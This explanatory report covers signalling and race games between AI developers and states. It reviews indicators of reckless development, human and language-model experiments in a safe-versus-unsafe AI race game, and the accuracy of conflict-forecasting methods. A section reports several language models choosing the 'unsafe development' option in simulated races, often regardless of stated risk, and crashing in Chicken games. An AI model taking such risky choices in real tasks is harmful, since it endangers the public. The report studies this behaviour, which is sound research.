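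Suppose war would leave each of two states 20 worse off, domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state, and the second state will wait only if it sees the first state's signal. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state will give up as much as 20 to avoid war. An aggressive state will give up as much as 120, because it avoids the war and later gains 100 from domination. An aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that a restrained state would, so the second state can't use the signal to tell them apart, and increasing the loss would deter the restrained state first.

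Patell and Guest find the same problem with instalment costs, which a state pays later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. In both cases, observers learn nothing from the expense because an aggressive state has more to gain from appearing restrained than a restrained state does. A company that plans to cut corners may also value a reputation for safety more than a careful company does. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence unless the spending makes it harder to cut corners later.

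A state that ties its hands incurs a penalty only if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 100, both types of state send the signal, so the adversary can't tell which type it faces. It doesn't need to, because even an aggressive state prefers to hold back. If the penalty is only 60, an aggressive state will send the signal, wait for its advantage and then break its promise for a net gain of 40.

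For a tying-hands signal to reveal type, an aggressive state must prefer immediate war to sending it. In the example, this requires a penalty of at least 120. The aggressive state must also expect to lose at least 20 if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the adversary will catch up. Immediate war, in which it loses 20, is then no worse for it than sending the signal or leaving its advantage unused. A restrained state can therefore send the signal while an aggressive one refuses, but only if the aggressive state is very afraid of losing its lead.

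Penalties this large are hard to arrange. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could use the chips remotely, but if it gained a decisive advantage, it might be able to take them back by force.

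Leaders can also change. If the second state would lose 200 from being dominated and 20 from war, it should wait only if it sees no more than a 10% chance that the first state will exploit its advantage. A 15% chance that a restrained government will lose office to an aggressive one exceeds that limit if the new government would break the promise, as the paper's calculation assumes. But a penalty of 100 for breaking it would still deter the new government unless it valued domination at more than 100, so changes of leadership matter most when the penalty is already too small.

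The game assumes that the decisive advantage is certain to arrive. If the second state thinks there is only a 25% chance that it will, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the first state is aggressive, because the combined chance is 10% (0.25 × 0.4). A modest signal that lowers its estimate of the chance of aggression from 45% to 35% would then be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic, so they think several weak measures together might work. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with records of restraint, or strengthen congressional control over first strikes.

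New rules for secret AI-derived weapons might reassure an adversary about how the United States would use them, but they might also backfire by convincing it that the weapons are close. A promise not to build certain systems requires even more trust, because the adversary would have to believe that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist in hidden data centres. Checking this might require the United States to reveal the location and use of most of its computing power.

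### The indicators analysts use

Most rivals won't deliberately signal their type, so analysts have to infer it from ordinary behaviour. The first five indicators in the table apply mainly to companies and the last four to states.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | How long the developer allows for finding faults | Better tools can shorten it safely, and a developer can count weeks in which little testing happened |
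| Published safety reports | What the developer tested and chose to disclose | The developer can leave out tests that went badly |
| Edits to safety policies | Whether the developer expects a promise to get in its way | Vague promises allow lower standards without an edit, and some edits only correct mistakes |
| Departures of safety staff | Whether insiders trust the developer | People also leave for money or other jobs, and unhappy staff may stay |
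| Access for outside evaluators | Whether the developer lets others look for faults | It can offer a weaker model, too little time or no right to publish |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a state can use | A state can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and may want them for ordinary business |
| Data-centre construction | How much capacity it plans to have, and when | The buildings may stand empty or serve other purposes |
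| Secrecy | How much the state wants to hide | It can hide weakness as well as strength |
| Central control | How easily a government could start or stop a crash programme | Formal powers may differ from real ones |

The evidence linking the company indicators to later conduct is weak. There are few frontier developers, and they have published safety policies only since 2023, so there are too few cases to estimate how often a given indicator preceded a reckless move. Forecasters have to reason instead about who would send each signal and why.

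Testing time is the most direct indicator of a reckless release, but outsiders often don't learn that a developer shortened its tests until after the release. They can still use this information to forecast the developer's next release. Comparisons with earlier releases should use similar models, because new types may need longer tests.

Safety reports are harder to interpret, since a long report may only show that the developer has the resources to write one. The most useful evidence is probably a change between reports. If the last report included a test of whether the model helps with weapons and the next one doesn't, the developer may have skipped the test or disliked the result. A report published weeks after the release also suggests that the developer didn't require it to be finished before releasing the model.

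Weakening a safety policy invites criticism, and a developer gains little by removing a promise it expects to keep. Removing one shortly before a major release is therefore a fairly strong warning. An edit that lets the developer race only if a competitor races first is more ambiguous, because it may be the kind of threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

It is easy to read too much into resignations. Suppose that in any year there is a 40% chance that a safety researcher at a reckless developer resigns in protest, compared with 20% at a cautious one. If an analyst initially puts the probability that a developer is reckless at 30%, one resignation raises it to 46%. If three people resign over the same dispute, an analyst who treats the resignations as independent evidence would raise it to 77%. The true figure may be much closer to 46%, since one disagreement caused all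 three. A resignation is more convincing if the researcher gives up a lot of money and describes a specific decision that others can check.

Evaluator access is potentially the best indicator, for the reason given in the Bayesian example, but the terms of access determine how much a reckless developer would have to fear. Evaluators who receive the final model a month before release and can publish whatever they find are a threat to such a developer, while those who get two days with an earlier version are not. Even generous access to one model reveals little about a more capable one that the company uses only internally.

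Chip purchases and data centres mainly reveal capability. A state that wants AI for its hospitals and one that wants to dominate its neighbours may buy the same chips. If 90% of both types would make a large purchase, a forecaster learns nothing about intentions from seeing one. The purchase can still help the forecaster estimate timing, which may matter more than whether a programme exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than whether it is arming. Analysts should therefore try to estimate completion dates from counts of chips and buildings, with wide margins for unknown improvements in algorithms.

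A sudden change in secrecy is probably more informative than secrecy itself. American scientists began concealing their fission results around 1940, as a bomb started to look feasible. But a state may also become more secretive because a rival has stolen its research. And South Africa's secrecy seems to have helped it avoid a race, so a secret programme doesn't always mean that a state wants to race.

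Central control makes it easier for a government to move quickly, but also to enforce a pause. It therefore makes large moves in either direction more likely, but doesn't help predict which. Rivals may also see central control where little exists. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. China could therefore read an American company's rushed release as a decision by Washington.

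Any indicator becomes less reliable once the rival knows that others are watching it. A developer can keep its testing period at eight weeks while moving testing staff to other work, and a government can move its most sensitive computing out of the buildings that satellites photograph. Several indicators that agree are more convincing if faking each one would require different people or resources.

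### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Forecasting a rival's response also requires knowing which signals the rival will notice. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. She compared how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term.

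She tested three explanations. If observers mainly respond to actions that involve sacrifice or risk, they should change their minds after invasions, withdrawals or arms control treaties. If they mainly respond to capabilities, their views should shift as the adversary's forces change. Her own explanation, which she calls selective attention, predicts that leaders will favour vivid personal information that fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services will favour whatever they are best at measuring.

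The third explanation fitted best. Leaders relied heavily on private meetings and paid attention to tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Neville Chamberlain and other British officials used Hitler's private assurances to judge his plans, although he gave up nothing by making them. Reagan's meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet intentions. Intelligence services concentrated on weapons and troops. Britain's military chiefs repeatedly judged the likelihood of war from the pace of German rearmament, and American intelligence did much the same with Soviet forces. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, estimating future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions and then inferring intentions from those estimates.

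Costly signals sometimes changed presidents' views of Soviet intentions. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's, and Gorbachev's concessions helped change Reagan's. But officials often disagreed about what such actions meant. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not see the invasion as evidence of a wider plan to expand, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was not reassured by Gorbachev's concessions. Neither man changed his view while in office.

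The Bayesian example shows how two people can draw such different conclusions. Seeing the rival grant evaluators access left the first forecaster thinking there was a 7% chance that it was reckless. Suppose a suspicious official starts at 70%. If the official accepts the earlier percentages for evaluator access, the same signal should lower this estimate to 28%. But if the official believes that half of all reckless developers would grant access as a trick, the estimate falls only to 66%.

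Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the judgments were correct, so her findings don't show that leaders should ignore personal impressions. All three cases involve Western democracies assessing authoritarian adversaries, and none involves companies. Her findings are still a reason to doubt forecasts that assume a rival will update on a costly signal according to Bayes' rule. If the same pattern holds for AI, cancelling a large data centre might influence a rival's intelligence service more than its leader, who might be more influenced by a meeting.

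## Do people and language models play race games as the theory predicts?

Most of the race models assume that players choose best responses. Real races are a poor test of this assumption, because outsiders seldom know the payoffs. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they can work out the best response and compare it with what people do.

### A race between paid volunteers

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Their game adapts the many-round model by Han and colleagues.

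Each participant ran a company and raced against one other participant. In every round both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had done. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each company also earned tokens: 1 each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

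If a company won or jointly won the race, its unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser kept its earnings from each round, however often it had played unsafe.

The table shows the expected earnings, in tokens, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

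| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. The other two races are stag hunts. At 60%, a player should play safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too. At 90%, 3% confidence is enough. The theory therefore predicts far more safe play at 90% than at 60%.

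Players can also vary their choices, which makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. Suppose a race with a 90% maximum risk lasts nine rounds. A player who plays unsafe in the first round and safe afterwards against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead, with a 10% risk of a setback. The expected payoff is about 99 tokens, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han added players who copy their rival's last choice, the equilibrium was to start safe and then copy when the maximum risk was 90%, and to play unsafe when it was 10% or 60%.

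The prediction for the 90% race depends partly on an odd rule that protects the loser from disaster, which can make losing better than winning. Over nine rounds against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who copies the rival's moves ends half a step behind and keeps 16.6 tokens, while the winner's expected total is only 11.8. In a real AI race, coming second would not protect a developer from a disaster caused by the winner's system.

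### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting data. They expected safer play at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time.

The researchers also expected attitudes to risk to affect how people played. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 tokens to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

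The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. This group played unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups in direct comparisons. But South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference was no longer significant. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

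Neither main prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han explored what else might explain the 2,888 choices made after the first round. Exploratory results need more caution because researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance. The table shows the coefficients from their fullest regression as changes in the odds of an unsafe choice. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect.

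| Predictor | Change in odds of unsafe play | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was unsafe (participant's own was safe) | 83% higher | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival (both last played safe) | 26% lower | 0.048 |
| Participant's first choice was unsafe | 24% higher | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A participant who would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe would thus have a 65% chance after seeing the rival do so. The regression that the researchers planned in advance gives each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe play. In that regression, the odds increased by only 33% (*p* = 0.057). Both estimates are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

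The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being a step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third when both players had just played safe. But when a participant had just played unsafe against a safe rival, each step ahead raised the estimated odds by about 19%. A regression with a single effect of position for everyone shows no clear effect. Unsafe choices also move a player forward, so people who often play unsafe tend to be in front, and the regression cannot fully separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

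Even the stronger results are hard to apply to AI companies. The participants were ordinary people playing one short race for a few pounds, whereas a developer's decision passes through managers, engineers and lawyers. In the game, a setback hurt only the company that took the risk. Real developers can also harm the public, which might make them more careful or might mean they bear less of the harm from their risks. Nobody played without a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how many unsafe choices were reckless.

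### Older experiments on patent races

Economists had already used patent races to test whether people respond to a rival's position as theory predicts. In these games, players spend money on research, and the first to finish wins a prize. Players make no choice about safety, but the theory makes clear predictions about who should try hardest.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which both the pace of research and the rival's spending are uncertain. The results gave the theory only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not move towards monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but investment generally rose with progress, so the tie may not have been the reason.

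Behaviour was closer to theory in a simpler race that Kassab and Xie (2025) describe in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Players chose no, low or high research effort, and a player who invested could also learn from a rival's research. In equilibrium, tied players both make a high effort, while a player two or more points behind gives up, which lets the leader reduce its effort. Participants made the most effort when tied, less when leading and least when behind. They still wasted some effort in unequal races where the theory predicted none.

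Each participant in that study played ten races, and they moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of their sessions. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played one race each, so some of their departures from theory might have disappeared with practice.

Followers in a patent race have a reason to give up, because research costs money even if they never catch up. Trailing players in the AI experiment lacked that reason, since an unsafe choice earned them more tokens immediately and carried no penalty if they lost. A forecaster who expects trailing rivals to gamble should therefore check whether they can afford to keep racing and what they would lose if the gamble failed.

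### Predicting imperfect players

Forecasts from best-response models can change abruptly when a payoff changes slightly. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with a series of prizes, in which small changes in the settings determined whether theory predicted lasting competition or an entrenched leader. Participants were much less sensitive to the settings, and a quantal response model, which allows for mistakes, fitted their behaviour better.

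In a quantal response model, people choose better options more often, but not always. If unsafe play has an expected payoff of *U* and safe play has an expected payoff of *S*, the usual formula gives the probability of choosing unsafe as

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−λ(*U* − *S*))],

where λ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. A player with λ = 0 flips a coin, and one with a very large λ almost always chooses the better option. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also correctly expects the other to make mistakes at this rate.

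In the race with a 60% maximum risk, if λ is 0.01 per token, there is an equilibrium in which each player plays unsafe throughout with probability 52%. Against a rival who does this, safe play earns 0.48 × 59 + 0.52 × 5.4 = 31.1 tokens on average, and unsafe play earns 0.48 × 48.6 + 0.52 × 27.2 = 37.5. The formula then gives a probability of unsafe play of 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−0.01 × 6.4)], which is again 52%.

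The next table compares this forecast with the participants' choices and with the evolutionary model that includes copiers. In that model, successful strategies spread through a population. The model's figures come from a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). These figures assume that earnings strongly influence which strategies spread.

| Share of unsafe play | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
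|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Quantal response (λ = 0.01) | 63% | 52% | 44% |
| Participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The quantal response forecast is much closer, partly because λ was chosen to fit the data. It also treats each player as choosing one plan for the whole race. Even with these advantages, it predicts a drop between 60% and 90% that the participants did not show.

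Fernández Domingos and Han likewise found that their evolutionary model fitted best when earnings had very little influence on which strategy players copied. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 tokens more has only a 62% chance of adopting it. They chose the model's strategies after seeing how people behaved, so the good fit is not an independent test of the model.

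To use quantal response on AI companies, a forecaster would need to estimate λ from earlier decisions with known payoffs, and no such record exists. The model is still useful in a more limited way, because it gives a forecast near 50% rather than a confident one when two options differ only slightly.

Level-k reasoning is another model of imperfect players, in which they think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

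In the 60% race, if level 0 flips a coin, level 1 plays unsafe because unsafe play earns 37.9 tokens on average, compared with 32.2 for safe play. Level 2 expects an unsafe rival and also plays unsafe. But if level 0 always plays safe, perhaps because players assume that a rival will keep its published promises, levels 1 and 2 both play safe. The forecast therefore depends on how level 0 is assumed to play, which the payoffs don't determine.

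In Chicken, the predicted move also depends on how many steps of reasoning a player takes. If a level 0 player races, a level 1 player gives way, a level 2 player races and a level 3 player gives way, so an analyst who overestimates a rival's reasoning by one step will predict the wrong move. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants what they had expected their competitors to do. The answers could help to test such a model, but the researchers are leaving the written answers out of their public data to protect privacy.

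### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, reported how language models play the same game. Each round, a program gave each model the maximum risk, the state of the race and both players' previous moves, then prompted it for a choice. The program kept score, so a model's arithmetic could affect its choices but not the rules. Each model played against copies of itself.

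The main comparison is between 340 people and seven language models, with 60 players from each model. Over the first five rounds, the people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Five of the seven models are small "nano" or "Flash" versions designed to be cheap and fast, although the paper calls them all frontier models.

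The averages don't show how uniformly most of the models played. An algorithm that grouped similar histories of the first five rounds found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into only three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its histories fitted none of the patterns. It responded to the race differently from people, although its average was close to theirs.

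This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because 60 runs of one model with the same instructions are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people. It still shows that an analyst running a war game, for instance, can't replace a varied group of people with many copies of a model.

The models also responded to risk in different ways, as figures for five of them show.

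| Share of unsafe play | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five models reduced its unsafe play to 2% at the highest risk. The Gemini models' play shifted in the predicted direction as risk rose, while the two GPT models' play barely changed. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a calculating player, choosing the unsafe option almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

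Several models responded far more to a description of the company's executive than to risk. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, whose attitude to risk was measured by their choice among six gambles, average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% for every choice. The two measures are not equivalent, because the description tells a model how to behave. Still, a forecaster would learn a great deal about a race between AI agents from reading the agents' instructions.

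Some of the models' choices may reflect confusion about the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers changed the story around the same game. They did not run the comprehension test on the other models, so it is unclear how well those understood the race.

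### When a story surrounds the payoffs

GT-HarmBench, the test by Cobben and colleagues, covers many more situations, but each side decides only once. It gives language models 1,535 invented scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Fifteen models, each playing both sides, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts and 77% in games of Chicken.

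Theory predicts mutual defection in all of those prisoner's dilemmas, so it was wrong about nearly half of them. Cooperation also varied widely between models facing the same payoffs. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time on average. They could evidently find the self-interested choice, but many chose differently when the decision involved weapons or patients. Testing theories with bare payoff tables may therefore make players look more predictable than they are in realistic situations.

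Information about a rival's intentions sometimes led to worse outcomes. In one variation, models were told that the players had exchanged messages or signed contracts before choosing. Mutual crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models often went straight when they predicted that the other side would swerve.

### Which inputs predicted choices best

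The rival's last choice was the best single predictor of what people chose. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict participants' choices from five facts about the race, and the rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the program's reliance on those facts. The round number accounted for 20%, position for 14%, the maximum risk for 12% and the participant's own last choice for 6%.

Even the best predictor improved forecasts only slightly. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on safe and unsafe choices, was 54%, compared with 50% from guessing. The improvement in Brier score is also small. Participants played unsafe in 58% of the rounds analysed, so always forecasting a 58% chance of unsafe play scores about 0.243. In a simpler version of the regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplies the odds that a participant plays unsafe by 2.3. This implies forecasts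 of about 67% after the rival plays unsafe and 47% after the rival plays safe, which improve the score only to about 0.233.

Payoffs mainly predicted the broad direction of behaviour, with somewhat more unsafe play when the risk was only 10%. Predictions based on payoffs greatly overstated the difference in play between 60% and 90% risk. A player's position in the race might improve the predictions, but its effect depends on how researchers analyse the data. The gamble that people chose before the race did not detectably improve them, so a chief executive's general reputation for boldness may be a poor guide to how a company will behave in a particular race.

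Language models were often easier to predict, but only with a separate forecast for each one. Forecasts based on the same five facts had a balanced accuracy of 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 53% for GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet's choices depended mostly on its rival's last choice, and Gemini's on the level of risk.

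## How accurate have forecasting methods been on decisions in conflicts?

Outside the laboratory, a forecaster usually has only a description of the two sides in a dispute and what they seem to want. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, tested how well several methods work with that kind of information.

### Game theorists, students and role-players

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real past conflicts and disguised most of them. In one, nurses went on strike over pay, and in another, artists occupied a major gallery to demand money from the government. Forecasters read a short description of a conflict and picked from a list the decision they thought most likely.

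Green compared three methods. Some students used their own judgement. Other students acted out the dispute in groups, with each student playing one of the people involved. They usually had up to an hour, and the decision the group reached became its forecast. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, 21 of whom provided forecasts.

The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the students using their own judgement 28%. Picking at random would have scored 27%. The game theorists owed much of their advantage over the students to one case, about a drug company's board, in which they were right 84% of the time. Nobody represented the company's customers in that case, so it involved no interaction between opponents. Without it, the game theorists' accuracy falls to 28%, as the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong pointed out in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002). (He is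 not the Armstrong of the race model.)

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped the drug case and added three others: an employee's grievance, a corporate takeover battle and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. It includes structured analogies, a method that *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested on the same eight conflicts.

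| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| New sales channel | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
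| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **46** | **62** |

Role-play predicted decisions more accurately than game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of role-play winning all eight would be 1 in 256. Yet 77 academics, students and practitioners, asked before they heard about the research, gave median guesses of 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

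Running several role-plays of the same conflict and taking the most common outcome helped even more. That outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, although on average only 67% of the role-plays of those seven ended that way. So a forecaster who used the share of role-plays with a given outcome as its probability would have been underconfident, at least on this small set.

Role-play may work because the players have to respond to one another, whereas someone thinking alone has to imagine every response. The drug case fits this explanation, because the role-players had no opponent to respond to and were right 76% of the time, slightly less often than the game theorists.

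### Was the test fair to game theory?

Several commentators on the 2002 study suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. Green therefore looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as civil unrest and disputes over shared resources, and chose the three new cases to match. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on these cases, but the role-players' accuracy was 63%.

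Eight hand-picked conflicts are a small sample. Erev, Roth and colleagues note that a single well-chosen game can prove that players don't always reach equilibrium quickly. But measuring how often a forecasting method works requires a large, representative set of cases, and nobody knows what a representative set of conflicts would look like.

A more serious objection is that the task did not require the game theorists to build a model. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. They spent under 40 minutes on each conflict on average, and Green concedes that there is no evidence that any of them constructed a formal game. Four of those who declined to take part said they lacked the information to make a prediction, and one of the four said the parties' preferences and the institutions involved were missing. Six others thought it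 inappropriate to apply game theory to the problems at all, one because the outcome would depend on the players' psychology.

The 31% therefore measures the judgement of people who know game theory, not how well a carefully built model would have done. But most real forecasts would lack the same information. An analyst predicting whether an AI company will cut its testing short doesn't know the company's preferences either. Game theorists who spent longer on their forecasts or had more experience were no more accurate.

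Role-play would probably be less than 62% accurate on a live dispute. Researchers wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, so the correct answer was always on them. They also knew the outcomes when they wrote most of the descriptions, and might have stressed the details that turned out to matter. Every method used the same materials, so this doesn't explain why role-play did better than the others. Independent replication would help, because Armstrong, who had long recommended role-playing, supplied the role-play results for three of the eight conflicts.

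### Structured analogies

People who forecast a conflict often look for a similar one from the past and stop once they find a case that supports their hunch. Green and Armstrong's method is meant to prevent this. Each expert lists as many similar conflicts as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the listed outcomes for the current conflict best matches how that one ended. An administrator then uses the outcome matched to the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

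For the telecoms takeover, one expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3) as analogies. The forecast was based on the bank case, which pointed to a takeover at the price originally offered. Instead, the bidder bought only the other company's mobile business, which was the outcome the lowest-rated analogy had pointed to.

Experts who forecast by analogy were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used their own judgement. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but this figure comes from only 23 forecasts across eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They counted experts who couldn't think of any analogy as using their own judgement, so the 46% applies only to experts who had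 a comparable case in mind.

After listing their analogies, the experts also gave their own forecasts, which contradicted the analogies in 22 cases. In those cases, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. In a related study summarised in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts using their own judgement were right less often when they were highly confident (28% of the time) than when they were not (41%).

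Finding good analogies is the hardest part of applying the method to AI. Experts who are asked whether a government will sabotage a rival's data centre can list attacks on nuclear reactors, but nobody has direct experience of a race to superintelligence. Questions about companies are easier, because many people have worked on products that managers launched before safety tests were complete.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

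In the 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed the best-known formal model for forecasting political decisions. For each actor with a stake in a decision, experts estimate three numbers: the outcome it wants (its position), its power, and how much it cares about the issue compared with other issues (its salience). Multiplying power by salience gives the actor's weight in the decision.

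Suppose that a government has to decide how many weeks AI developers must test a model before release. The numbers are invented.

| Actor | Position (weeks) | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Head of government | 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Small developer | 6 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Regulator | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

The opening forecast is the weighted median, the position with half the total weight on either side. The running total of the weights, starting from the lowest position, passes 50 at the head of government, so the forecast is five weeks.

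The model then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which actors consider demanding that others adopt their position. Suppose only the large developer makes a demand in the first round, asking the head of government to accept two weeks. In an open contest, the small developer and the regulator would side with the head of government, whose position is closer to theirs. The large developer would have 45 of the 100 units of weight behind it, and so a 45% chance of winning. It would gain three weeks if it won and give up three if it lost, so the expected value of a contest is 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 3 = −0.3 weeks.

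But the head of government has a salience of 0.2, which the model treats as a 20% chance of resisting. The demand therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 3 = 2.34 weeks for the developer, so the developer makes it. If the head of government gives way, 65 units of weight support two weeks and the forecast drops from five weeks to two. The full model covers every pair of actors, includes an estimate of each one's attitude to risk, and repeats the process until further bargaining is no longer worthwhile.

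Bueno de Mesquita and his supporters often claim that his model is about 90% accurate. Much of the support for this figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who described the agency's use of the model in *FACTIONS and Policon* (1987). The agency had applied it to political questions in more than 30 countries, and Feder reported that the model's forecasts were accurate about 90% of the time. However, he gave the same figure for the agency's traditional analysis. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more precise, and in Feder's terms hit the bull's-eye twice as often.

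The 90% figure alone is therefore no evidence that the model beat ordinary analysis, and it probably means that many of the questions were fairly easy. More precise forecasts would still be valuable, even if they were no more accurate. But the people who evaluated the model worked inside the agency and were using it themselves, and outsiders could not rescore the forecasts because most were classified.

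Critics have also questioned how much the bargaining calculations add to what the experts provide. In the example, the result depends on one expert's estimate of how much the head of government cares about the issue. Raising that salience from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the developer's demand worth −0.45 weeks, so the developer stays quiet and the forecast remains at five weeks. *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006) compared several models on European legislation, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's. A simple average of positions, weighted by power and salience, predicted outcomes at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models. If that holds more widely, most of the accuracy comes from asking knowledgeable people what each party wants and how much it cares.

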